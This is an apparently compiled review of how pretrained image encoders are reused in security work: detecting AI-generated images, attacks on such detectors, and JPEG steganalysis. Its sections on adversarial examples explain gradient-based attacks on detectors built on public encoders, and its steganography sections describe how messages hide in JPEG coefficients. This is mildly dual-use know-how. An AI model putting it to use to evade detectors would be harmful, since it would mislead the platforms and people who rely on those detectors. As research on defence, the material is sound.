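# Pretrained Model Features in Adversarial and Security Tasks

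## How pretrained features are reused, and two meanings of transfer

A pretrained encoder is a neural network, trained on a large, general dataset such as photographs from the web, that turns each input into a list of numbers called the input's features, or representation. Other systems can use these features, even for tasks that nobody had in mind when training the encoder. Many papers call the encoder a backbone and call large pretrained image encoders vision foundation models. Two common ones are CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions, and DINOv3, which learned from images alone.

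Security engineers reuse encoders because examples of attacks are scarce and labelling them takes expertise. Attackers also keep changing their methods, so a detector trained only on last year's attacks soon goes out of date. Li, Kundu and colleagues (2024) surveyed this reuse in *Transfer Learning for Security* and found it mostly in network intrusion detection and malware classification. Some researchers even convert malware files into images and classify them with networks trained on ordinary images.

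Researchers have tried the same approach for detecting AI-generated images, deepfakes, and the printed photos and screen replays that people hold up to face-recognition cameras. They have also tried it for steganalysis, which is detecting hidden messages in ordinary-looking files, and for detecting malicious network traffic and chatbot misuse. For chatbot misuse, the features come from the chatbot's own internal activations.

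### From an input to a score

An encoder *f* turns an input *x* into a list of features *f(x)*, often about a thousand numbers long. When the encoder was first trained as an image classifier, engineers usually remove its final classification layer and use the output of the layer just before it. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) did this in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*

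Security researchers also use "features" in an older sense, to mean quantities that an analyst chose to record. In *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues, 2020), for example, the features of network traffic might be counts of packets, bytes and protocols. An encoder instead learns its features from data, and nobody chooses what each number represents.

The simplest way to build a detector on these features is a linear probe. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

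score = *w·f(x)* + *b*

Suppose an image has three features, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe's weights are 1, 0.5 and −2, with *b* = 0.3. The score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8. A fixed function, the sigmoid, then converts the score to a value between 0 and 1, in this case about 0.69. The detector for AI-generated images in *SSAFE* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) labels an image as fake if this value is at least 0.5, so this image would be labelled fake.

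Training a probe means finding *w* and *b* from labelled examples while the encoder stays fixed. This problem is small, and it is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Researchers can therefore also use probes to measure what information the encoder's features contain. If one weighted sum separates real images from fake ones, the features already held the difference in an accessible form.

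A poor probe result doesn't necessarily mean that the features lack the relevant information. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compared two probes on the same unchanged encoder, PE. One started from random weights, and the other started from PE's embeddings of the phrases "AI generated" and "a real photo". Across nine collections of images from the wild, the first averaged 84.8% and the second 92.9%. Both probes used identical features, so the first had failed to use some of the information in them.

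### Frozen encoders, full fine-tuning and LoRA

An encoder is frozen when its weights stay fixed for the new task, though usage varies a little. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reserves "frozen" for a component that is never trained in the new system, and uses "locked" for one that is trained at an earlier stage and then kept fixed. The difference matters for claims about general features because a locked encoder has already learned something about the task.

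In full fine-tuning, by contrast, training continues on the new task and every weight in the encoder can change. Salman and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with frozen features on twelve image-classification tasks, using networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A conventionally trained network reached 91.9% on recognising pet breeds with its features frozen and 94.4% after full fine-tuning. The figures for recognising aircraft models were 38.5% and 86.2%. ImageNet contains many dogs, which probably explains much of the contrast. Frozen features do well when the original training required similar distinctions, because a probe cannot add a distinction that the encoder discarded. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) makes the same point about tumours and rare diseases, and warns that good probe results on tidy benchmarks can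 overstate how well frozen features will work in practice.

Full fine-tuning is expensive, though, and attack data is seldom plentiful. Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models*, give both as reasons for a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which they applied to 30 image encoders for detecting attacks on face recognition. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix *W* alone and trains a small addition to it:

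*W′* = *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

*B* and *A* are two thin matrices, *r* is their shared inner dimension (the "rank"), and *α* sets how strongly the addition counts. Because the matrices are thin, LoRA trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the example of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8. Full fine-tuning would adjust all 16,777,216 numbers in that matrix, while LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or one for every 256. The reduction across a whole network can be larger still, because engineers don't have to adapt every matrix. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports a 10,000-fold cut in trainable numbers for the language model GPT-3.

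In the usual setup *B* starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained network and moves away from it only as far as the data requires. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that, for language models, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but fell behind once a dataset exceeded what the added matrices could store. Most security datasets are small, which favours LoRA. Whether to adapt the encoder at all is less settled. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* reports that, for AI-generated images, studies using frozen probes and studies using light fine-tuning have reached opposite conclusions.

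### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector gives three real photographs the scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three fakes the scores 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, where a higher score means "more likely fake". With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies two of the three real photographs and two of the three fakes correctly. Balanced accuracy is the average of those two rates, here 67%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the remaining fake without flagging any more real photographs, which raises balanced accuracy to 83%.

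So the result depends on the threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve avoids having to choose one by plotting the share of fakes caught against the share of real photographs wrongly flagged at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly picked fake scores higher than a randomly picked real photograph. The six images make nine such pairs, and the fake scores higher in all but one, where the fake scores 0.4 and the real photograph scores 0.6. The AUC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A detector with a high AUC can still be unusable, because even with a perfect ranking, the threshold can be set badly.

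Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is misleading when one class is much more common. Lee and colleagues tested an older detector, CNNDetection, that correctly passed 98.2% of real images but caught only 11.6% of fakes. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, was 54.9%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. On a stream with nine real images for every fake, the same detector would have a plain accuracy of about 90%.

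### Adversarial examples

All of these measures assume that nobody is working against the detector. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. It is usually written *x* + *δ*, where *δ* is the change and *ε* is the limit on its size.

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) set the limit at *ε* = 8/255, a common choice. Digital images normally store each pixel as three values from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Researchers rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 means eight of the original steps, or about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker may alter every pixel within this limit, and people often cannot see the changes.

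Finding a good *δ* uses the same mathematics as training. Training uses the gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly, to adjust the weights and reduce the error. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient for each *pixel* instead, and adjusts the pixels to increase the error. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step, changing every pixel value by the full *ε* in whichever direction raises the error. The repeated version takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and trims the total change to *ε* whenever it exceeds that limit.

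Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran both attacks with a looser limit of 16/255. Against ResNet-50, the image classifier on which they computed the gradients, one big step succeeded 49.2% of the time and ten small steps succeeded 99.6% of the time. When they tried the same altered images on a vision transformer, a classifier with a quite different design, the single step succeeded 11.9% of the time and the ten steps only 7.5%, which shows that tailoring an attack closely to one model can make it less effective against others.

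Limiting the size of changes, as is done with pixels, suits images and audio better than other security data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that altered network traffic or software still has to work, and that attacks that treat it like an image tend to produce files that could not exist in practice. Real attackers also often don't use gradients. In one study NIST cites, attackers evaded a commercial phishing detector by cropping, masking or blurring their images.

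### What the attacker knows

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, so much depends on what the attacker has. NIST distinguishes three cases:

- A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its design and training data.
- A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the inside, though they may be able to submit inputs and look at the answers.
- A grey-box attacker is somewhere between the two. They may know the design without the weights, for instance, or know which features the system uses.

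The grey-box case naturally fits a detector built on a public encoder. For a linear probe, the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels is *J(x)*ᵀ*w*, where the matrix *J(x)* describes how each feature responds to each pixel. Anyone who has downloaded the encoder can compute *J(x)*, because it doesn't depend on the probe. The attacker then lacks only *w*, which contains about a thousand numbers, while a large encoder contains hundreds of millions. They could also collect real and fake images and train their own probe.

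A surrogate is a model that the attacker fully controls and uses to build adversarial examples meant for a different target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes the strictest version, in which the attacker sends no queries to the target while preparing the attack. The defender therefore has no suspicious trial inputs to notice.

Researchers measure such attacks by their success rate, but they calculate it differently. Mamede and colleagues include only images that the target classified correctly before the attack, while Wang and colleagues include all adversarial examples. Suppose a detector catches 800 of 1,000 fakes before an attack. After the attack, it misses 400 of those 800 and still misses the other 200. The success rate is 50% by the first method (400 of 800) and 60% by the second (600 of 1,000). The first method better measures the attack's effect because the second also counts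 the detector's existing mistakes.

### Feature transfer and attack transfer

Researchers use "transferability" to mean one thing for pretrained features and another for adversarial attacks. Feature transfer, which an engineer building a detector wants, occurs when features learned for one purpose are useful for another. Attack transfer, which the engineer wants to avoid, occurs when an adversarial example made on one model also causes a different model to make a mistake.

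In *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) define and compare both kinds of transfer, calling feature transfer "knowledge transferability". To measure feature transfer, they keep the source model fixed and train the best possible simple function on its outputs for the new task. The less error remains, the better the transfer. When the simple function is linear, this method is a linear probe.

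Liang and colleagues use a ratio as one measure of attack transfer. It is how far an input change built on model 1 shifts model 2's output, divided by how far the best change of the same size built directly on model 2 shifts it. If the transferred change shifts the output by 1 unit and the direct one shifts it by 4, the ratio is 0.25. A ratio of 1 would mean that the attacker loses nothing by building the attack without model 2. Because the ratio ignores the direction in which the output moves, they added another measure that captures it.

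They then proved that, for small changes to the input, high attack transfer between two models indicates high feature transfer, and vice versa. Their experiments also showed a positive correlation. Intuitively, if two models respond similarly to the same small changes, a simple function can turn one model's outputs into something close to the other's, and a change that disrupts one will tend to disrupt the other. The two kinds of transfer tend to rise together, but one does not determine the other, so a test showing that an encoder's features detect fakes well does not measure how easily an attack carries over to the detector.

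### Four views of feature reuse

Researchers draw four conclusions from this. Some of them are compatible, because a detector that catches ordinary fakes may still fail against a deliberate attack.

- General features are enough for detection: a good pretrained encoder with a very simple classifier on top can do the work of a specialised detector.
- Much of the reported success comes from flawed tests, for example through data leakage, in which test information reaches the training data and inflates the results.
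- Pretraining passes on weaknesses, because a detector inherits the encoder's non-robust features, patterns that help it predict correctly but that a tiny change to the input can reverse.
- Robustness can be passed on too, if the encoder's developer uses adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples so that small changes no longer flip the output.

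## The case that general image features are enough to detect AI-generated images

### From generator fingerprints to general features

Early detectors relied on traces that particular generators leave. Many generators enlarge an image in stages as they build it, which leaves regular patterns in neighbouring pixels and unusual amounts of fine detail. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection*, review detectors built around such traces and warn that ordinary compression and resizing can remove many of the traces.

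Other researchers had a network learn the traces from data. Wang, Zhang and Owens (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, trained a standard image classifier on real photographs and on fakes from one generator, ProGAN. It also recognised fakes from ten other generators, which suggested that all the generators shared some flaw. This classifier, CNNDetection, missed most fakes when Lee and colleagues tested it years later.

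Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, tested the ProGAN-trained classifier on images from a diffusion model, a newer kind of generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The classifier correctly identified 99.6% of the real photographs but only 3% of the fakes, compared with 63% of the fakes from CycleGAN, a generator from the same family as ProGAN. They concluded that the classifier had learned to recognise that family's pattern and put all images without it, including diffusion images, in the real class, which they called a "sink" class.

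The method that later papers call UnivFD uses features that were not trained for detecting fakes. It runs each image through an unchanged CLIP encoder to get 768 features, then classifies them with either a linear probe or nearest-neighbour matching, which gives a new image the label of the training image with the closest features. Both classifiers used only ProGAN fakes and real photographs for training. On generators outside ProGAN's family, mostly diffusion models, the probe averaged about 82% and nearest-neighbour matching 82–84%, while versions of the older classifier scored 53–58%.

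When Ojha and colleagues trained the whole CLIP network instead of leaving it frozen, its accuracy across all 19 test sets was 60.6%, against 81.4% for the probe on the frozen network. Both detectors started from the same network and were trained on the same images, so CLIP's design alone can't explain the probe's advantage. The choice of pretrained encoder also matters, because probes on networks trained on ImageNet generalised much less well.

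Transfer also worked in the reverse direction. A probe trained on diffusion images ranked fakes from ProGAN's family above real photographs with an average precision of 97.3%, compared with 60.2% for the older method. (Average precision, like AUC, scores the ranking rather than any single threshold.) *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues, 2024) then showed that a CLIP-based detector needed only a handful of example images from one generator to work on several others, including commercial tools such as DALL-E 3. If so few examples are enough, most of the useful information must already be in the features.

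### Newer encoders and images from the wild

After UnivFD, many researchers still built specialised detectors, adding their own components or training procedures to CLIP or DINOv2. *Simplicity Prevails* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the plain linear probe and replaces the encoder with a newer one.

Every probe was trained on real photographs and fakes from a single generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, without adding blurred or compressed copies to make it more robust. The probes were compared with eleven existing detectors, including UnivFD. Ten of these were trained on the same images as the probes. The other, DDA, was tested with the weights its developers released, because its training data is the method's main contribution. DDA trains DINOv2 on real photographs and on copies of them that have passed through part of an image generator.

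The tests covered three kinds of material. GenImage is a standard benchmark with images from eight generators. AIGI-Holmes and AIGI-Now contain fakes from more recent generators, some of them commercial. The "in the wild" figure averages four collections (Chameleon, WildRF, SocialRF and CommunityAI) that other researchers gathered from social media and AI-art sites. The generator and editing history of these images are often unknown. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent for selected detectors.

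| Detector | GenImage | AIGI-Holmes | AIGI-Now | In the wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 + probe | 96.4 | 97.2 | 86.4 | 94.0 |
| PE + probe | 93.8 | 97.8 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| MetaCLIP 2 + probe | 89.2 | 94.2 | 90.7 | 84.2 |
| SigLIP 2 + probe | 94.5 | 97.3 | 84.3 | 82.2 |
| DINOv2 + probe | 85.2 | not reported | not reported | 63.6 |
| UnivFD | 81.7 | 78.4 | 53.1 | 61.7 |
| DDA | 89.0 | 96.3 | 69.5 | 85.0 |
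| OMAT | 94.6 | 87.7 | 61.5 | 63.6 |
| AIDE | 76.8 | 97.0 | 67.2 | 56.5 |

OMAT, the best specialised detector on GenImage, trails the DINOv3 probe by less than two points on that benchmark but by 30 in the wild. Most of the specialised detectors failed in the wild because they labelled nearly every image real, a failure Ojha and colleagues had already described. On Chameleon, one of these detectors, NPR, correctly labelled 99.9% of the real images but only 4.6% of the fakes, while the DINOv3 probe correctly labelled 93.3% of the real images and 89.5% of the fakes.

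The new encoders didn't always beat specialised designs. DDA beat the MetaCLIP 2 and SigLIP 2 probes in the wild, and on AIGI-Holmes it came within about a point of DINOv3. DINOv3 was mediocre on AIGI-Now, where MetaCLIP 2 did best. An encoder chosen using one benchmark could easily be the wrong choice for another.

Even a detector with the best of these figures would cause problems on a large platform. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 uploaded images are fake. At DINOv3's rates on Chameleon, the detector would catch about 90 of them but also flag about 660 real images.

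Still, the difference between DINOv2 and DINOv3 is hard to dismiss. With the same probe and training images, accuracy in the wild rose from 63.6% to 94.0%. Zhou and colleagues think the newer encoders do better largely because their pretraining data contained many AI-generated images. The worry is that this data may also have included some of the test images.

*Brought a Gun to a Knife Fight* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, had already tested for this with Midjourney images posted after the encoders' training data ended and private campus photographs that had never been online. The DINOv3 probe scored 94.5% on this set, while PE fell to 68.1% and MetaCLIP 2 to 51.4%, close to guessing. PE caught 91.7% of the new fakes but wrongly flagged more than half of the private photographs. The strongest results in the wild therefore carried over to new images for DINOv3, but not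 for the other encoders with the same simple training.

### Do specialised designs add anything?

Zhou and colleagues tested whether specialised detectors had lost only because they used old encoders, by putting new encoders into three of them. With PE, AIDE improved from 57.4% to 91.4% on Chameleon, but a plain probe on PE scored 95.9%. Effort, a detector that normally uses CLIP, rose from 58.8% to 76.1% with PE. DDA got worse with every new encoder they tried, dropping from 82.4% to 75.1% with DINOv3.

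They take this as evidence that specialised components limit what a good encoder can do. The AIDE result supports this view fairly well, because the new encoder added 34 points and the specialised components then seem to have taken a few away. DDA's result is weaker evidence, since its developers designed its training around DINOv2, and a method that suits one encoder may need considerable adjustment for another.

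Later specialised detectors, designed around modern encoders from the start, have done better. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* compared several on nine collections of images from the wild. The DINOv3 probe averaged 94.3%, while a specialised detector called ARA reached 97.2%, with roughly half the errors. Specialised design can evidently still help.

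The simple approach has also improved, though. The same paper's text-based starting point for the probe, which had helped PE, raised the score from 81.4% to 98.5% for MoEViE, another encoder trained on images and text. The finished detector is still a linear probe. With the text alone and no training images, MoEViE scored 91.6%.

There is also evidence that older encoders can support better detectors than a plain probe shows. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) describes PROBE, a specialised training method using fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, with which DINOv2 averaged 93.9% across seven test sets. These test sets differ from those of Zhou and colleagues, so the figure isn't directly comparable with DINOv2's 63.6% in the wild. Still, it suggests that using a newer encoder is a good way to improve a detector, but not the only way.

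### Choosing better training images

PE's false alarms on private photographs suggest that changing only the training images could be a simpler way to improve detection. Lee and colleagues did this in SSAFE, using a linear probe on a frozen PE encoder.

After its first training run, on 45,000 images from AIGI-Holmes, the probe scored 99.9% on that benchmark's own test. On SocialRF it caught 99.5% of the fakes but recognized only 41.8% of the real photographs as real. The real images in the training set came from older research collections such as ImageNet, and few of them resembled the sharp, high-resolution photographs that modern phones take. The probe had apparently learned to treat high quality as a sign of a fake.

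So they added 5,000 recent, high-quality photographs. Then they cut the enlarged set from 50,000 images to 10,000 by removing near-duplicate generators. They measured how far apart the generators' images lay in PE's feature space, grouped similar generators and kept a few from each group, which reduced the sources of fakes from 28 to eight.

For the final test they built RealWorldBench, which combines phone and stock photographs with fakes from 28 recent generators. They trained the same kind of probe on four different sets:

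| Training set | Images | Real photographs passed | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGIBench | 288,000 | 65.6% | 78.4% |
| OpenFake sample | 50,000 | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| AIGI-Holmes plus modern photographs | 50,000 | 96.8% | 95.3% |
| Curated subset | 10,000 | 98.3% | 94.4% |

The first two rows show how badly a good encoder can perform with the wrong training images. The last two rows have nearly equal results, so choosing the generators carefully mainly reduced the amount of training data needed. Overall accuracy was 94.9% with eight randomly picked generators and 96.4% with the curated set. The modern photographs probably account for most of the drop in false alarms.

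The test behind the 98.3% may have been easier because Lee and colleagues took some of the training photographs and some of the test photographs from the same stock-photo site, Pexels, though the images were different. The curated probe also did worse on some generators than its average for fakes, catching only 72.4% of images from Ideogram and 74.8% from Halfmoon, both commercial generators. On AIGIBench, which Lee and colleagues didn't build, the probe scored 89.4%, still ten points above the best specialised detector they compared.

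Lee and colleagues also disagree with Zhou and colleagues about encoders. They found that real and fake images separate clearly in PE's features but overlap in DINOv3's, whereas Zhou and colleagues got their best results in the wild with DINOv3. Both findings can be true, because DINOv3 seems to generalise better when the training fakes come from one old generator, while a probe can make good use of PE when it is trained on varied fakes and modern photographs.

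### Reading more than the last layer

A linear probe normally uses only the encoder's final output, but some information may fade as an image passes through the encoder's many layers. In *Reading, Not Adapting*, Guo, Dong and Gu (2026) built ReMoT, a detector that collects information from every layer of a frozen DINOv3.

ReMoT processes each image as both an ordinary colour image and a wavelet transform, which splits the image into a half-size blurred copy and three half-size maps of fine detail in different directions. Both versions pass through the same DINOv3 weights, separately at first. Partway through the network, each version starts to receive information from the other, mostly from the same area of the image. Two lists of learned numbers, called fusion queries, gather information from both versions at each layer without affecting how the image itself is processed. A linear classifier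 then uses the queries to decide whether the image is AI-generated. Training adjusts only 3,074 numbers in total.

Using fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 for training, ReMoT averaged 91.2% across eight groups of benchmarks. A probe on DINOv3's last layer averaged 84.2%. Guo and colleagues then removed parts of the design to see where the seven points came from:

- Reading every layer of the ordinary image alone gave 86.6%.
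- Adding the wavelet version but keeping the two versions separate gave 87.0%.
- Letting the versions exchange information gave the full 91.2%.

Reading more layers therefore helped a little, and the exchange between the two versions helped more. This fits only a loose reading of the claim that general features are enough. DINOv3's weights never change, but the exchange was designed for this task and alters the features they produce.

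DDA averaged 85.8% in these tests, slightly ahead of the plain DINOv3 linear probe. The probe scored 83.1% on Chameleon, while Zhou and colleagues had reported 91.4%. The most likely reason for the gap is model size, because Guo and colleagues used a much smaller version of DINOv3 than the seven-billion-weight model behind the earlier result. If so, the simplicity of a linear probe is slightly misleading, because the higher score depends on a very large network.

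### Edited, recaptured and shared images

These successes all involve images that a generator made from scratch. Zhou and colleagues also tested photographs in which a generator had replaced one region. Probes on the four modern encoders detected between 45% and 62% of them, depending on the encoder and the editing tool. Zhou and colleagues attribute the misses to pooling, which condenses the features of all parts of an image into one list. If the edit is small, the unedited part of the image dominates that list. The probes also missed nearly all real photographs that had only passed through a generator's autoencoder, the component that compresses and rebuilds images.

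Effort caught 77–80% of the edited images in the same test, but its specialised design may not account for all of that success. It also wrongly flagged 82% of the real photographs in WildRF, an in-the-wild dataset, so it may have caught some edits by calling most images fake. The edit test has no published results for unedited photographs, which would show whether it did.

UnivFD scored only 66.6% in 2023 on face swaps, a familiar example of a local edit. Lee and colleagues exclude edited images from their definition of a fake, and report that accuracy fell considerably on face swaps even when they trained on all of AIGIBench.

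Fully generated images become harder to detect after someone rephotographs them or shares them on social media. Zhou and colleagues used a collection with three copies of each image: the original, a recaptured copy photographed from a screen or print, and a copy sent through a social-media app. The DINOv3 probe caught 93.0% of the original fakes, 64.7% of the recaptured ones and 71.2% of those from social media. It still identified at least 95% of real photographs correctly in all three cases, so almost all the added errors were missed fakes. PE caught only 54.8% of the recaptured fakes.

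The specialised detectors' performance dropped far more. DDA fell from 89.5% to 29.8% after recapture and to 53.2% after sharing on social media, and NPR caught 0.2% of fakes that had gone through an app. General features are thus the better choice for shared images, but a detector using them still misses three in ten fakes there, where detection matters most. Xu and colleagues give the example of a fabricated photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon, which spread through verified accounts on X and caused a brief dip in the stock market.

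Training on damaged images may recover some of the lost accuracy. Guo and colleagues trained ReMoT with blurred, compressed, resized and noisy copies, and its accuracy on Chameleon fell only from 90.2% to 86.3% under heavy JPEG compression. But on the original GenImage images, DDA scored 89.0% under the same compression and ReMoT scored 83.0%. These tests applied one kind of damage at a time. Xu and colleagues argue that benchmarks should apply several in sequence, because people can do the same to disguise a generated image.

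## Detecting hidden messages with networks trained on ordinary photographs

Steganography means hiding messages, and steganalysis means trying to detect them. *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes malware that reads its instructions from meme images on social media, and employees who smuggle confidential documents past company filters inside photographs.

Detecting hidden messages is a harder test of general features than detecting AI-generated images, because hiding a message doesn't change what the picture shows. The original image, called the cover, looks identical to the copy containing the message, called the stego image.

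### How a message hides in a JPEG

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed wave patterns, from flat to finely striped. The strength of each pattern is called a discrete cosine transform (DCT) coefficient. The software divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Lower quality settings use larger steps, which makes the file smaller.

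To hide a message, a steganographer raises or lowers some of these whole numbers by one. *JPEG Steganalysis Based on Steganographic Feature Enhancement and Graph Attention Learning* (Liu, Yang and Wu, 2023) describes how each change spreads over all 64 pixels of its block when someone opens the file. For a pattern that varies both across and down the block, the JPEG formula limits the change in any pixel to a quarter of the step size. With a step of 4, that is at most one grey level out of 255.

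Content-adaptive methods also choose where to make the changes. They give every coefficient a cost *ρ*, which is high where a change would be easy to detect. In a clear sky, neighbouring pixels predict each other so well that a small departure stands out, so the cost is high. In foliage or gravel, the same change is lost among irregular detail. The chance of raising a coefficient by one, which equals the chance of lowering it by one, is usually

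*β* = e^(−*λρ*) / (1 + 2e^(−*λρ*))

where the software sets *λ* so that the whole image has room for the message. If *λ* is 1, a coefficient with a cost of 1 changes about 42% of the time, and one with a cost of 5 changes about 1.3% of the time. J-UNIWARD, UERD and J-MiPOD, three widely studied methods for JPEGs, differ mainly in how they calculate the costs.

Researchers measure message length in bits per non-zero AC coefficient, where "AC" excludes the coefficient for a block's average brightness. With a payload of 0.4 bits per coefficient, an image with 100,000 such coefficients holds 40,000 bits, or about 5,000 characters of plain text.

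Object recognition seems like poor preparation for detecting hidden messages. A network that names the animal in a photograph should give the same answer for clean, noisy and compressed copies, so its training pushes it to ignore the kind of variation that a hidden message adds. Liu and colleagues point out that the repeated filtering and shrinking inside an ordinary image classifier also weaken faint signals layer by layer.

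Many purpose-built detectors begin with high-pass filters, which compare each pixel with its neighbours so that most of the picture cancels out and the noise remains. SRNet, the standard purpose-built network, instead learns its own filters and keeps the image at full resolution through its first layers.

### The ALASKA II competition

In 2020, networks trained on object recognition dominated ALASKA II, a steganalysis competition on the data-science site Kaggle. The organisers supplied 75,000 unaltered images, called covers, a third of them at each of the JPEG quality settings 75, 90 and 95. They also supplied three copies of each cover with hidden messages, made with J-UNIWARD, UERD and J-MiPOD respectively. The average payload was 0.4 bits per non-zero AC coefficient. The organisers hid longer messages in textured images than in smooth ones so that all the messages would be about equally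 hard to detect.

The competition scored entries by weighted AUC, which gives extra credit for catching stego images with few false alarms. Let *A* be the area to the right of the ROC curve up to a detection rate of 40%, and *B* the area to the right of it above that rate. Then

wAUC = (2*A* + *B*) / 1.4

A perfect detector has *A* = 0.4 and *B* = 0.6, so it scores 1. Random guessing scores about 0.59, compared with 0.5 under ordinary AUC.

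Almost all the leading teams fine-tuned networks that had learned to recognise objects in ImageNet. One prize-winning team, mostly from Binghamton University, then compared several such networks with SRNet. Yousfi, Butora and colleagues (2020), in *ImageNet Pre-trained CNNs for JPEG Steganalysis*, report a weighted AUC of 0.9385 for the best of them, EfficientNet-B7, and 0.9227 for the best version of SRNet. (Their printed formula divides by 3 instead of 1.4, but that would cap the score at 0.47, far below these results.)

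Switching from SRNet to EfficientNet-B7 brings a modest gain, removing about a fifth of SRNet's shortfall from a perfect score. A change in how SRNet was trained helped more. Researchers usually put each cover and its stego copy in the same training batch, because SRNet may otherwise fail to learn anything from a random start. When Yousfi and colleagues dropped this pairing in the later stages of training, SRNet's score rose from 0.8934 to 0.9227, nearly twice the gain from EfficientNet-B7.

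The pretrained networks were much more convenient, though. Fine-tuning them was far quicker than training SRNet from scratch, and one pretrained network could handle all three quality settings about as well as three separate ones. SRNet did better with a separate version for each setting.

The accuracy advantage did not appear on ALASKA I, an earlier dataset with twice as many images at each quality setting. A smaller EfficientNet made slightly more errors than SRNet on three of the four hiding methods tested. On J-UNIWARD, for example, the error was 5.03% for EfficientNet and 4.55% for SRNet. Yousfi and colleagues suggest that pretraining mainly reduces the amount of training data needed, so it helps less when data is plentiful. That is plausible, but the ALASKA I test also used smaller images, longer messages and mostly different hiding methods, and the EfficientNet had already been trained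 on ALASKA II. A cleaner test would vary only the number of training images.

The ALASKA II comparison has a similar problem because EfficientNet-B7 differs from SRNet in design and is many times larger, and larger networks generally did better in these tests. Without results from an EfficientNet trained from scratch, we can't tell how much of the 0.9385 score came from ImageNet pretraining.

### What the first layers discard

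The same study contains a cleaner experiment on network design. Ordinary image classifiers shrink the image almost immediately, because recognising a dog doesn't require every pixel and smaller images take less computation. MixNet-S, a small pretrained classifier, does this in its first layer with a "stride" of 2. The layer moves its filters two pixels at a time, which halves the image's width and height.

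MixNet-S scored 0.9213 with its normal first layer and 0.9353 when Yousfi and colleagues changed that layer's stride to 1, which keeps the full resolution. The gain was almost as large as the gap between EfficientNet-B7 and SRNet. The change requires more computation because later layers have about four times as many positions to process.

They then kept the stride at 1 but added average pooling, which replaces each small patch of values with its mean. The score fell to 0.8445, although the image was the same size as in the original network. With both a stride of 2 and average pooling, the score fell to 0.8046.

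The difference arises because averaging cancels the fine, irregular variation that carries the hidden message. If a message raises two of four neighbouring values by one and lowers the other two by one, their average doesn't change. A stride of 2 also discards information, but it doesn't blur the filter outputs it keeps.

Pretraining did not make up for early downsampling. Networks built on the opening layers of ResNet, a popular image classifier, reduce an image's width and height to a quarter before most of their processing begins. Yousfi and colleagues tested such networks, all pretrained on ImageNet, and found them generally weaker than SRNet trained from scratch. Features learned from photographs can therefore help with steganalysis only if the network's first layers preserve the hidden signal.

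### Which kind of pretraining helps

A second Binghamton study gives a better measure of the effect of pretraining, because it gives the same network several different starts. Butora, Yousfi and Fridrich (2021), in *How to Pretrain for Steganalysis*, trained SRNet on one of three tasks using ImageNet photographs:

- naming the object in the picture
- detecting messages that they had hidden with J-UNIWARD
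- predicting the JPEG step sizes, which they call a "silly" task because anyone can read the answer from the file

They then trained each network to detect messages in 14,000 grey-scale covers from two unrelated collections, and compared it with an SRNet that started from random weights. The table gives the detection error, the average of the false-alarm and miss rates at the best threshold. Guessing would give 0.5. MiPOD hides messages in the pixels of uncompressed images, so its results also show whether pretraining on JPEGs helps with another format.

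| Starting point for SRNet | J-UNIWARD, quality 75 | J-UNIWARD, quality 95 | MiPOD, uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.0754 | 0.1895 | 0.1554 |
| Object recognition | 0.0817 | 0.2150 | 0.1839 |
| Predicting step sizes | 0.0906 | 0.2103 | 0.1752 |
| Steganalysis | 0.0573 | 0.1704 | 0.1396 |

Pretraining on object recognition made the final detector slightly worse than random initialization did, while pretraining on steganalysis cut the error at JPEG quality 75 by about a quarter. These results complicate the usual explanation that the ALASKA II winners owed their advantage to general features learned from photographs.

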